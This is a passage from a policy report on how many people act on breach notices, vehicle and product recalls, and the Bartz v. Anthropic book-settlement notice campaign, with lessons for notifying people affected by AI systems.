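Among those who remembered a notice, 44% already knew about the breach when it came, most often from media reports. But publicity alone often doesn't lead people to read about a breach. *What breach?* (2020) analysed the web browsing of 303 people and found that only 16% had visited any page about six widely reported security incidents. One was the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company, which affected almost everyone with an Equifax credit file. Some of the other 84% may have heard about the incidents on television, but they hadn't read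 about them online, where they would have found out what to do.

### What people say they did

RAND found that 62% of people offered free credit monitoring or similar help said they had accepted it. An official at Experian, which sells such services, put the usual share at less than 10%.

The figures may differ partly because they cover different groups. RAND could ask only people who remembered both a notice and an offer, while a monitoring company can count everyone who was eligible. If only one in six people remembered the offer, and 62% of those accepted, about 10% of the whole group would have signed up. Ablon and colleagues also suggest that some people misremembered accepting, or merged several offers into one. The lower figure is a safer guide for an AI company planning a remedy, because the company needs to know what share of everyone affected will act.

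The Equifax breach exposed data about roughly 147 million people. A 2019 settlement offered them free credit monitoring, or up to $125 if they already had monitoring. By December 2019 the administrator had received about 15 million claims, equal to about a tenth of the number of people affected. Only about 3.3 million people, or 2.2% of those affected, asked for the monitoring.

A tenth is a good result for a settlement of that size, but many people clearly wanted the $125. The settlement had set aside only $31 million for those payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full, and the FTC eventually urged people to choose monitoring instead. The 2.2% may understate interest in monitoring, since some people already had it from an earlier breach or from Equifax's own offer in 2017, but it is still far below 62%.

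People may be more willing to take small steps. In RAND's survey, 51% said they had changed a password or PIN after their latest notice, and 22% said they had done nothing. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) cites several studies in which between a quarter and half of users changed their passwords after a breach or a reset message. Changing a password takes a few minutes and has an obvious benefit, whereas credit monitoring means giving another company one's personal details.

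### Why so many do nothing

Zou and colleagues interviewed 24 people about the Equifax breach for *"I've Got Nothing to Lose"* (2018). Many understood that identity theft was a risk but took few precautions. Some thought they had too little money to attract a thief, some put off acting until something went wrong, and some found the precautions too much trouble.

Not freezing credit files after a breach notice may be reasonable for the average person. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, put the cost of identity theft from the Equifax breach at between $263.8 million and $1.72 billion, including victims' lost time and medical expenses. Spread over 147 million people, that is about $2 to $12 each. Many people would value the hour spent freezing their files at more than that. But the losses fall on a small minority who lose far more, and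 nobody knows in advance who they will be.

Sometimes people also can't do anything useful in response to a notice. A person can cancel a bank card but can't replace a medical history. One of RAND's respondents explained, "I cannot change my health insurance." A notice about AI training could easily produce the same reaction if the developer can't remove someone's data from a finished model.

Bad writing makes notices less useful. Zou and colleagues examined 161 breach notices for *You "Might" Be Affected* (2019) and found them long and hard to read. Many obscured how likely the reader was to be affected. They often buried the recommended steps in dense paragraphs and gave little indication of which were urgent. In RAND's survey, 18% of people said the company had never told them what kind of information it had lost, which makes it hard to know whether to call a bank or change a password.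 California's required headings should help, although a company can still write something evasive under each one.

Real notices also look much like scams. One person in RAND's survey turned down free monitoring because the sign-up process asked for a credit card number. Equifax worsened the problem by directing people to a new website, equifaxsecurity2017, rather than a page on its own site. To show how easily criminals could imitate it, a software developer built a fake site with the words in the address reordered, and Equifax's Twitter account sent customers there. A message inside an account the person already uses avoids much of this risk.

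Delay is a more serious problem. US companies have on average taken as long as the law allowed to notify people, according to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues. Alkarmi and colleagues found that identity theft rose after very large breaches once they allowed a month or two for victims to discover it. So a letter sent on day 60, the last day HIPAA allows, may reach some people after their identities have been stolen. The deadline is also counted only from the day the company discovers the breach. Intruders were inside Equifax's systems from May 2017, but the company didn't notice until 29 July, and it told the public 40 days later, on 7 September. California's present deadline would have fallen on 28 August, unless an exception applied.

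Faster notices are likely to be vaguer, since companies know less in the first few days. A short early warning followed by a fuller message would deal with this, though it would double the number of messages.

The legal scholar Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues cite in a study of breach laws, argues that too many notices could make people ignore them all. Just over half of those who remembered a notice in the year before RAND's survey had received two or more. Such notice fatigue is plausible, but low uptake is weak evidence for it, because people may ignore even their first notice if it offers them little. Requiring notice only when harm is likely would reduce the number sent, but it would leave the breached company to judge the harm, and the company has a strong incentive to find none.

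### Effects on companies

Cate objects more broadly that a breach notice is too little when a breach causes real harm, since the victim is left to deal with it, and a waste of money when it doesn't. Supporters reply that notices also give companies a reason to prevent breaches. Letters, call centres and bad publicity cost money, so a company may invest in security to avoid them, and its customers benefit even if they throw the letter away.

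The best-known test of breach laws is *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). It used identity theft complaints to the FTC from each state between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers compared changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that had not, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

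Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so breach notification laws prevented about 2% of the total. That would be up to 190,000 people a year, based on the 8.9 million Americans who were victims in 2005. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed by the 2% fall estimated in an earlier version of the research, but in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* he still supported the laws for making companies bear more of the cost. Notices also cost little compared with most ways of preventing crime, and up to 190,000 fewer victims a year is a worthwhile result.

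The true effect could be larger. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects customers in states without such a law, which makes the difference between states look smaller. Notices may also prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise not have reported. However, the study measured complaints rather than crimes, and it couldn't separate the effects of customers' actions from those of companies' actions.

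Raviv Murciano-Goroff studied companies directly, reconstructing when about 214,000 of them updated their web server software before and after California passed its breach notification law. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues report that firms headquartered in California installed updates one to four weeks earlier than others. Intruders often get in through outdated software, so this is good evidence that the law changed firms' behaviour without any customer having to respond.

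Companies may fear the cost of responding to a breach more than losing customers or a fall in their share price. In RAND's survey, only 11% of people stopped dealing with the company after their latest notice, although another 23% gave it less business. One study that Romanosky and colleagues describe found that share prices fell briefly, by just 0.6% on the day of an announcement. Home Depot, a chain of hardware shops, spent $300 million after a 2014 breach on steps that seem to have persuaded most customers to stay.

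If companies protect data to avoid the cost of notifying people, substitute notice weakens that incentive for the largest breaches. Public notices about AI training would have the same problem. A developer can publish a page about its training data for almost nothing, so requiring one gives it little reason to use less personal data, unless the page draws regulators' attention or leads to lawsuits.

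Notices to other companies can also protect people who take no action themselves. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest telling banks and credit rating agencies about large breaches so that they can watch for fraud. For an AI hiring tool, the equivalent might be telling the employers that used it, who could then reopen the rejected applications.

The benefits to individuals may be shrinking as other defences improve. Alkarmi and colleagues found that identity theft victims who had received a breach notice had lower costs than other victims in 2008, but by 2021 the costs were almost equal. They attribute the general fall in victims' costs since 2016 largely to chip cards and better fraud detection, which protect customers whether or not they read a notice.

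### Breaches at AI companies

AI companies' own breaches show whom they can contact. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day and published an explanation four days later. It said it had contacted the subscribers whose payment details might have been visible. The explanation did not mention contacting the people whose conversation titles other users had seen.

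The November 2025 breach was at Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data with OpenAI until 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and began notifying the affected organisations and users directly. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations or passwords. OpenAI warned people to watch for fake messages, which are a danger when thieves know someone's name, email address and account type.

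OpenAI did not learn whose data the intruder had taken until 16 days after the breach was discovered, and the announcement came a day later. Both California law and the GDPR expect a supplier to inform its client, which then tells the people affected. This makes sense because a developer would recognise OpenAI's name but might delete an email from Mixpanel. However, it adds a delay that OpenAI could do little about. Deployed AI often involves a similar chain. A rejected job applicant knows the employer, but the supplier of the ranking software may be the first to learn that the software was faulty.

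The intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 involved a wider mix of people. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents got into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026).

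It is unclear whether Anthropic wrote to each of those customers. It could easily have done so, since the agents found contact details. But California's law doesn't require notice when only names, email addresses and salaries are exposed, so a company in this position may have no duty in that state to tell anyone. Internal messages can also mention people who have no account with the company and whose addresses it has never held. OpenAI could email its account holders within a day of receiving a list, but a company would have to read the messages to find everyone mentioned in them.

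## How many owners act on a product recall

Responding to a car recall takes more effort than filling in a claim form. The owner has to book a repair, give up the car for a few hours and perhaps take time off work. Yet owners in the United States get roughly two-thirds of recalled vehicles repaired, while the weighted mean claims rate in the FTC's settlements was 4%. The danger of driving an unrepaired car explains some of the difference. Cars also have number plates, so a state agency usually has a record of who owns them.

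### From defect report to free repair

A US vehicle recall starts when a manufacturer, or the road safety regulator NHTSA, decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. The manufacturer files a report identifying the vehicles, the problem and its plan for a free remedy. It then has 60 days to write to the owners by first-class mail, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). If no repair is ready by then, it must still write to them, and write again when the repair is ready.

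Most manufacturers find owners by buying state registration records through data companies. A federal privacy law restricts the use of these records but allows it for safety recalls. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study for Congress, reports that in older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. It also reports that one manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be getting its notices. In a pilot project that sent canvassers to people's homes, nearly half of the registration details were inaccurate, mostly because the owner had sold the car or moved. These figures probably overstate the problem for recalls in general, because owners with correct addresses are more likely to have had the repair already.

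A franchised dealer does the repair at the manufacturer's expense. The manufacturer reports the recall's progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years and then once a year for three years.

### What the completion rate leaves out

NHTSA calculates the completion rate from these reports:

**completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)**

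In March 2025, Toyota began writing to owners about a small recall over airbags that might not deploy. By July 2026 it had remedied 1,389 of 1,716 vehicles and listed 135 as unreachable, according to its sixth quarterly report to NHTSA (2026). The completion rate was 81%, or about 88% if the unreachable vehicles are left out. Vehicles that a dealer inspected and found to need no repair count as remedied.

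It makes sense to leave scrapped cars out of the completion rate, but manufacturers can also exclude a vehicle as unreachable because the owner never got the notice, which hides failures of notification. In the Takata airbag recall, manufacturers classed up to 30% of some older groups of vehicles as unreachable. If manufacturers exclude 30 of every 100 recalled cars as unreachable and dealers fix 50 of the other 70, the completion rate is 71%, even though half of the recalled cars haven't been repaired. NHTSA can't independently check manufacturers' repair or exclusion figures.

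Completion rates also depend on when they are measured. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2018) explains that the agency's first report to Congress used each manufacturer's latest figures and found that 67% of vehicles had been repaired. The rate fell to 60% when the agency recalculated it at the fifth quarterly report. The fifth quarter has been the usual point of comparison since then. *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (Cliff and Kolly, 2021) uses it for recalls from 2014 to 2018, and NHTSA's annual recall report (2026) also uses it. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 uses the eighth quarter instead but gives no overall average.

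| Source | Recalls covered | When measured | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff and Kolly | Major car makers, 2014–2018 | Fifth quarter | 60% |
| NHTSA, January 2025 | Major car makers, 2010–2022 | Fifth quarter | 61% |
| NHTSA, April 2026 | Vehicle recalls, 2012–2022 | After at least five quarters of reports | 65.8% |
| NHTSA, March 2026 | All vehicle types, 2024 | Fifth quarter | 73.4% |
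| NHTSA, 2025 list | Individual recalls | Eighth quarter | 0% to 100% |

The apparent improvement to 73.4% may shrink, because the figure covers only the 2024 recalls that already had five quarters of reports or had reached 100%. It leaves out many recalls whose repairs became available late, and these tend to have lower completion rates.

None of these figures measures how many owners responded to a recall letter, because a dealer may fix a recalled car when its owner brings it in for an oil change, even if the owner never opened the letter. An AI company could similarly show people a notice, or correct a decision, the next time they log in.

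### Why older cars go unrepaired

NHTSA tested thirteen possible influences on completion rates and found that three predicted them best: the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, the manufacturer, and the delay before a repair was available.

A vehicle's age has the largest effect on whether its owner gets the recall repair. After Toyota recalled Camrys in 2013, owners had 88% of the 2013 models repaired, compared with 37% of the 2003 models. Figures from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, show a similar fall, from 83% for newer vehicles to 44% for those five to ten years old. Owners take new cars back to dealers for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer has the first buyer's contact details. Older cars have often changed hands, and their owners tend to use independent garages. US law also allows used-car dealers to sell most vehicles without doing the recall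 repair, so the new owner may not know about the defect.

The completion rate was roughly 80% when owners heard about a repair within 60 days of the defect report, and about 50% when they had to wait more than a year. Presumably, some people who hear about a danger before anyone can fix it lose interest or forget. AI companies therefore have a reason not to announce a remedy long before they can provide it, although an early warning may still help people protect themselves.

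The differences between manufacturers are harder to interpret. Subaru's rate for 2018 to 2022 was above 80% and BMW's was 49%, but they recalled different cars for different faults. NHTSA has no data on owners' incomes or on how dangerous they thought the fault was. Its model, which uses only the three main factors, came within ten percentage points of the true rate for 61% of recalls.

Inconvenience also matters, since a free repair can still cost someone a day's wages. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair, and only half were willing to travel up to ten miles.

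### Twelve years of Takata recalls

Takata made airbag inflators whose propellant could degrade in heat and humidity. A degraded inflator could burst when it went off and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. At least 28 people have died in the United States and more than 400 have been injured, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026).

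By November 2014, car makers had repaired only about 6% of the almost 8 million vehicles they had recalled over the previous two years, Insurance Journal reported. Replacement parts were scarce, and the recall kept growing. By September 2017, dealers had fixed 36% of 31.5 million vehicles, according to figures from the recall's independent monitor reported in Insurance Journal (2017).

By then, NHTSA had scheduled the scarce parts to go first to the most dangerous cars. The monitor also pressed manufacturers to do much more than send the required letter. Manufacturers texted, emailed and phoned owners, sent them postcards and visited them at home. Some offered free towing, loan cars or a mechanic who would come to the owner. In focus groups, people who had ignored several notices often couldn't remember getting any. Many thought the airbag might simply fail to inflate, so the monitor recommended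 words such as "kill" and "explode" in place of "defective".

The sender also mattered. Some owners thought the manufacturers' letters were scams or sales pitches, so state motor vehicle departments sent letters under their own logos. Further repairs rose by an average of 219% after these mailings, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). In Virginia, the toll road operator helped send about 37,000 emails to account holders with unrepaired cars, and completion rates were eight to ten times higher than with other methods. Toll companies need current contact details to bill people, so some of the gain probably came from better addresses.

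These multiples may be less impressive than they sound. If 1% of owners would have booked a repair in a given month, a 219% rise takes that to about 3%. Most of the evidence comes from pilot projects and comparisons of repairs before and after a mailing, and NHTSA acknowledges that there is no body of scholarly research on which recall messages work. A more useful figure comes from a larger programme, in which motor vehicle departments in four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls of all kinds and nearly 2 million repairs followed. That is about one in five, a good result for recalls that owners had not yet acted on, though some owners would have booked a repair anyway.

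Sustained effort can produce very high repair rates for a small, urgent group. Manufacturers told owners of certain 2006 Ford Rangers not to drive them, and the repair rate rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October, according to NHTSA. The rate for high-risk 2001 to 2003 Hondas reached 96%. By January 2021, manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million recalled inflators (some cars had two), or 75%.

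The remaining owners have been hard to reach. More than 5 million vehicles still had defective Takata airbags in February 2026, according to Digital Dealer's *CARFAX* (2026). A later count by CARFAX, a vehicle-history company, found nearly 5 million, or about one in eight of the more than 40 million recalled, Dealership Guy reported. Part of the recent drop came from owners scrapping old cars. In February, Fiat Chrysler told owners of its last 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them, but warned that its notices might miss people whose contact details were out of date (Click2Houston, 2026).

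Australia achieved a higher completion rate, 99.9%, by making the repair compulsory and temporarily refusing to register unrepaired cars. On 1 December 2026, the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata victims asked US states and territories to adopt a similar rule for registration renewals, inspections and sales, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*. NHTSA warns that such rules are hardest on poorer households and people who don't speak English. The rules are also a poor model for AI. The state can reasonably stop someone driving a car that may injure a passenger, but it would make little sense to penalise a rejected job applicant for not asking for a new decision.

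In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles with a different type of Takata inflator. None of these inflators had burst, but tests suggested that they might also degrade. Toyota's list includes Corollas from 2003, and the company expects replacement parts by early 2027, so many of its owners have old cars and must wait for the repair.

### Products without a register

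Household products such as toasters aren't registered with the state. Even within NHTSA's recalls, products without state registration have much lower repair rates than vehicles. Owners had 67% of the vehicles recalled in 2023 repaired, while the rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment were all 27.1% or lower. NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to vehicle registration, which makes accurate owner information easier to get. Between 2021 and 2024, the other products' rates ranged from 5.3% to 57.3%, while the rate for vehicles never fell below 61.5%.

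The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of most household goods in the United States, reports a "correction rate", the share of recalled products that a company has repaired, replaced, refunded or taken back. At a 2017 workshop, its staff put this rate at about 65% overall but only about 6% for products already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected products were still in warehouses and shops, where companies could find them. For example, a company that recalls 100,000 heaters, 63,000 of them unsold, would reach a 65% correction rate by recovering all the unsold heaters and 6% of the 37,000 in people's homes. Nearly 35,000 heaters would remain in use or unaccounted for.

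The CPSC put the consumer correction rate at around half when companies could contact buyers directly. Direct notice probably explains much of that rate, but companies are also more likely to have contact details for buyers of expensive products, which people have more reason to keep and repair. The 6% figure may be too low, because it counts products that people threw away before the recall and could no longer return.

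Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required businesses, and online marketplaces where relevant, to directly notify every affected consumer they can identify, using the contact details they have. If they run a loyalty scheme or product register, they must let customers give separate contact details for safety messages only. When they can't contact everyone, they must also publish a clear recall notice through the channels likely to reach the most people. The notice can't include words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".

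AI services could also collect a contact address at sign-up that they may use only for safety messages. This would let users hear about a fault without agreeing to marketing, but it would not help people whose posts a developer scraped.

### Repairs by remote update

Manufacturers can now fix some faults by sending new software to the car. Recalls that relied wholly or partly on such updates covered 6.8 million vehicles in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2025. The manufacturer still has to notify the owner, but the software repair doesn't require a trip to the dealer.

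In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because its driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta, could break traffic rules, for example by rolling through stop signs. Tesla fixed this with a software update, which had reached 96.5% of the cars by the eighth quarter. An earlier software update, for windows that might not reverse when they hit an obstruction, reached 99.3% of about 1.1 million cars. But when Tesla had to inspect bolts in the back seats of 3,470 cars, it completed only 74.3% of the inspections. All of these recalls involved fairly new cars from one manufacturer, so age explains little of the gap.

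A completed recall may not remove the danger. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to add warnings and checks to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later, after crashes involving cars that already had the update, NHTSA began investigating whether it was adequate. Completion rates count the cars that received a repair, so regulators need separate evidence that the repair worked.

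Waymo runs its fleet of driverless taxis itself, so it has no private owners to notify of a recall, but it still needs a working repair. In 2026 it issued two safety recalls on the same day, and one still had no fix on 30 November, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A company that controls its fleet can at least restrict where the cars go, or take them off the road, while it looks for a fix.

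### How far this carries over to AI models

An AI model that runs on its developer's servers is even easier to update than a Waymo taxi. The developer replaces the model once, and every user gets the new version. The developer doesn't need to know who the users are, have their current addresses or schedule repairs. For correcting future behaviour, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, this is much better than asking millions of users to act.

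A developer loses this advantage once it has released the model for anyone to download. It can publish a corrected version, but it may not know who has the old one and can't make them replace it. The problem is milder when business customers keep using an older hosted model because their software depends on it, since the developer knows who they are and can eventually switch that model off.

Even a perfect update doesn't help people the old model has already harmed, and recalls have the same limit. Replacing Takata's airbag inflators prevented further injuries, but people who had already been injured had to seek compensation separately. Likewise, correcting a hiring tool doesn't reopen applications it has already wrongly rejected. The employer would have to run those applications again or contact the applicants, and can do neither if it has deleted the records.

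Silent updates can make past harm harder to discover. An applicant who suspects that the tool was biased may test it after the update and find nothing wrong. Car makers have to tell owners about a safety defect even when they fix it remotely. A similar rule for AI would require the developer to tell companies that used the faulty version what was wrong and when, so they could look for the people affected. They could do this only if they had recorded which version of the model handled each decision.

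## The Anthropic book settlement: finding and paying authors

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the fullest test so far of notifying people whose work an AI developer copied. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and a year later it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The authors' lawyers then had to identify the books the settlement covered, find their owners and get them to respond.

### Downloading, not training

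The lawsuit began as a challenge to AI training, but the settlement is about piracy. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use, a defence in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He did not excuse the company's downloads from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). That July he certified a class covering only those downloads, as the Authors Guild explains.

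Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of their books, but kept any claims over what its models write and over anything it did on or after 25 August 2025. The company must destroy the pirated files. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it also stated that no part of either library was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

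A settlement letter therefore told an author that Anthropic had downloaded her book, but not that the company had used it to train Claude. Press coverage blurred this difference. For example, the Associated Press's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reported that Anthropic had used the pirated copies to train Claude.

### From seven million files to 482,460 works

Anthropic opposed the class action partly because it had no list of the people whose books it had downloaded, according to the class's lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). But the company had downloaded a catalogue for each library, with fields such as title, author and ISBN, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*.

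Anthropic gave the lawyers about seven million files, roughly five million of them from LibGen. The lawyers and their experts spent thousands of hours matching the files to owners. They took ISBNs and ASINs (Amazon's product numbers) from the catalogues, the books' text and copyright registrations. They got the names of authors and publishers from Copyright Office records and book-trade databases, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*.

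To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or ASIN, and its owner had to register it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to be made either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The five-year limit let the court presume that the registration details were correct. The other deadline determined whether owners could claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss.

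The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* summarises how the lawyers narrowed down the files. About 3 million were duplicates, and another 2.5 million were in languages other than English and mostly had no US registration. That left 1.5 million in English, many of them registered too late or not at all. The final list had 482,460 works, about 12% of the four million non-duplicate files. Owners eventually filed claims covering about 11% of those four million, or 6% of all the files Anthropic copied if duplicates are counted.

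The lawyers argued that the list was reliable because Anthropic had the chance to add to it. The $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 works, so the company could have added about 17,500 more at no extra cost and protected itself from lawsuits over them, but it added none. This is modest evidence, since Anthropic may not have looked very hard for missing books.

### Who was left out

The list excluded about 3.5 million works, many of them foreign. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that foreign owners are less likely to register works in the US because they don't need registration for basic copyright protection. The class also excluded employees of federal agencies, even if their books had nothing to do with their jobs.

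Owners of books not on the list can still sue, but few who registered too late for statutory damages would do so alone. They would have to prove a loss, and Alsup suggested at a hearing that damages might be as low as $1 to $10 a book, because Anthropic could lawfully have bought and scanned a cheap copy.

Many of these owners may also never find out that Anthropic downloaded their books. The settlement's search tool covers only books on the list. The Atlantic magazine published a searchable version of LibGen, but it dates from 2025, years after Anthropic's downloads. The publisher Macmillan promised to compensate authors whose books it had failed to register, but Writer Beware points out that Macmillan will have to work out whether those books were among the seven million files.

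### Finding the owners

The settlement administrator, JND, got addresses from publishers, authors' groups and other records, and searched the web for more. Large publishers had until 10 November 2025 to hand over their authors' contact details, and JND sent the notices about three weeks later. For all but 86 of the works, it had an address for someone connected with the work.

JND sent 419,985 notices by post, and 71,159 of them (17%) came back. It also sent 293,515 emails, of which 22,782 (8%) were undeliverable. In the FTC's sample, by contrast, emails failed slightly more often than letters. Authors' postal addresses may be less reliable because a copyright registration can be decades old.

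These notices were for 594,945 potential class members. For 506,194 of them (85%), at least one notice was not returned. These members accounted for 99.5% of the works, partly because one large publisher with a working address can account for thousands of books whose authors have moved.

One objector, Pierce Story, complained that the campaign had located only 66% of the authors on the list. The lawyers replied with the 99.5% figure, but reaching a book's publisher doesn't mean reaching its author. The court also counted authors and publishers together when it found that notice to 506,194 people was within the 70–95% range that the Federal Judicial Center considers reasonable. The notice therefore met the legal standard, but the court's finding doesn't show how many authors it reached.

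### What 91.3% measures

On 19 March 2026, eleven days before the deadline, the lawyers reported 99,450 claims for 264,809 works, or 54% of the list. By 16 April, claims covered 440,490 works, or 91.3%. Writer Beware reported a rate of 92.77% from the approval hearing in May.

The court called the response overwhelmingly favourable and compared the 91.3% with an 86% claims rate in an unrelated class action. The 91.3% is a share of works. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's deputy general counsel said more than 91% "of authors and publishers" had claimed, which is incorrect. The court's order gives no final number of claims, but reports put the number of claimants at about 120,000.

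| | People | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | 594,945 potential owners | 482,460 |
| Notice not returned | 506,194 (85%) | 480,114 (99.5%) |
| Claimed by 19 March | 99,450 claims (20% of the row above) | 264,809 (54%) |
| Claimed in the end | About 120,000 claimants reported (24% of notices not returned) | 440,490 (91.3%) |

The 24% figure is more comparable to the FTC's 9% median because both are shares of people. It is still a very good response rate, about the same as the 22% in the Facebook face recognition settlement.

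But the 24% is uncertain. A publisher that claimed thousands of books may count as a single claimant, and some claimants may have heard about the settlement without getting a notice. Some recipients had nothing to claim, for instance because they had written a book for hire and never owned the rights. The list of recipients may also include duplicates, since the Authors Guild told authors what to do if they received several emails with different ID numbers. If a quarter of the 506,194 recipients were duplicates or owned no rights, 120,000 claimants would be 32% of the rest.

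The share of owners who get money could be higher than the share who filed claims. When one owner claims a book, the administrator automatically sends a cheque to every other owner it can identify. Publishers had to put authors' contact details on the claim form, so an author who ignored every letter can still get her share if her publisher responded. She also got another notice and 70 days to file her own claim. This resembles an automatic remedy, but it works only because books have co-owners who know how to contact each other. It wouldn't work for people who posted on a forum, because they have no publisher to file for them.

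### Why owners claimed so many works

The money is probably the most important reason. Each work was worth about $3,000, while many of the settlements in the FTC's study paid less than $10. A publisher with 1,000 books on the list could expect about $1.5 million after giving half to its authors, so it could justify paying staff to file the claims. The settlement website also offered owners of many works a separate address for help with bulk claims.

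The timing of the claims supports this explanation. Owners claimed another 175,681 works after 19 March, when the lawyers were still waiting for some of the largest class members to file. If about 20,000 more claimants came forward then, each added more than eight new works on average, compared with fewer than three per claim before. That looks more like publishers submitting their catalogues than individual authors remembering the deadline. Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the Guild's aggressive push to remind authors, which probably helped, but reminders alone would be unlikely to produce so many works per claim.

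Claiming was also fairly easy. Owners could search the list online, and because Anthropic had already agreed that every listed work qualified, they did not have to prove that the company had downloaded their book. The website had 1,077,135 unique users by 19 March, about twice the number of people whose notices weren't returned. Many users must have heard about the settlement elsewhere or been checking books that turned out not to be listed.

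Some authors will have heard about the settlement from trade bodies. Groups for romance, crime and science fiction writers passed on the notice, as did publishers' associations and literary agencies. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025) lists some from Canada and the United Kingdom. A message from a writer's own guild is much less likely to look like a scam than one from an unknown administrator. Dozens of lawyers also answered class members' questions by phone, email and video call.

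Advertising probably mattered less. JND sent a press release to about 5,000 media outlets, and its advertisements appeared more than 100 million times on websites and social media. But the *Brooks* settlement with Thomson Reuters was also advertised heavily, and less than 1% of that class filed valid claims. News coverage may have helped more than the advertisements, since the case was a major story among writers.

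No part of the campaign was an experiment, so these explanations are hard to separate. Most of the advantages also came from the long-established publishing industry, and Anthropic could not have created them for people outside that industry.

### The cost of notice and claims

JND estimated its expenses at about $15 million, which is 1% of the fund. That comes to about $25 for each of the 594,945 people it sent notices to, or $34 for each claimed work. Notice alone cost less, because the estimate includes handling claims.

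The estimate leaves out much of the work of identifying the books, because the class's lawyers did it and were paid separately, out of the fund. They first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million, and the court awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. That award covers the whole lawsuit, so the cost of the list can't be separated out.

In *Brooks*, which relied on public notice, the administrator expected to charge just over a cent per class member. Spending $25 a person is easy to justify when the payment is $3,000 a book, but it would use up a $25 payment. At $25 a person, a developer would pay $250 million to notify ten million people and process their claims, though some costs would probably not grow in proportion to the number of people.

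### Objections to the notice

The court received 54 objections and comments, several of them about the notice. Two authors, represented by the same lawyer, called it "a tool of suppression" that steered people towards filing claims and hid what their cases might be worth. The court disagreed. The notice gave the range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000 per work, and explained how to opt out. Alsup had also reviewed its wording several times. This is a good answer to the complaint about hidden value, but a range that wide would not help many authors decide whether $3,000 was a fair offer.

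The same two objectors said they had too little time because some court filings stayed sealed until 21 January 2026, eight days before the original opt-out deadline. The court had extended that deadline from 29 January to 9 February, about ten weeks after the notices went out. It pointed out that its main rulings had been public throughout and that its guidance required only 35 days.

Late requests to opt out show that the notice worked better for some authors than for others. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, tried to leave the settlement at the end of June. The court refused because JND had mailed three notices to his correct address, and one bore a stamp showing that he had received it. Another author, Castells, said he never got a notice. He heard about the case from his aunt and co-author, Esquivel, and opted out a week late. Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and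 speaks Spanish, said she couldn't understand the notice and had no translation. The settlement website is available in English and French but not Spanish. She had also had a stroke. The court let both of them leave.

350 people validly opted out on time, removing 1,802 works from the settlement. That is about seven people for every 10,000 whose notices weren't returned, compared with one in 10,000 in the FTC's median settlement. Larger sums give people more reason to sue separately, and outside firms had also urged people to opt out, sometimes misleadingly, according to the class's lawyers. Anthropic (2026) told the court that six authors who opted out sued it and seven other technology companies in December 2025. They are seeking up to $150,000 per work, so the notice helped them by letting them refuse the settlement money.

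### From approval to payment

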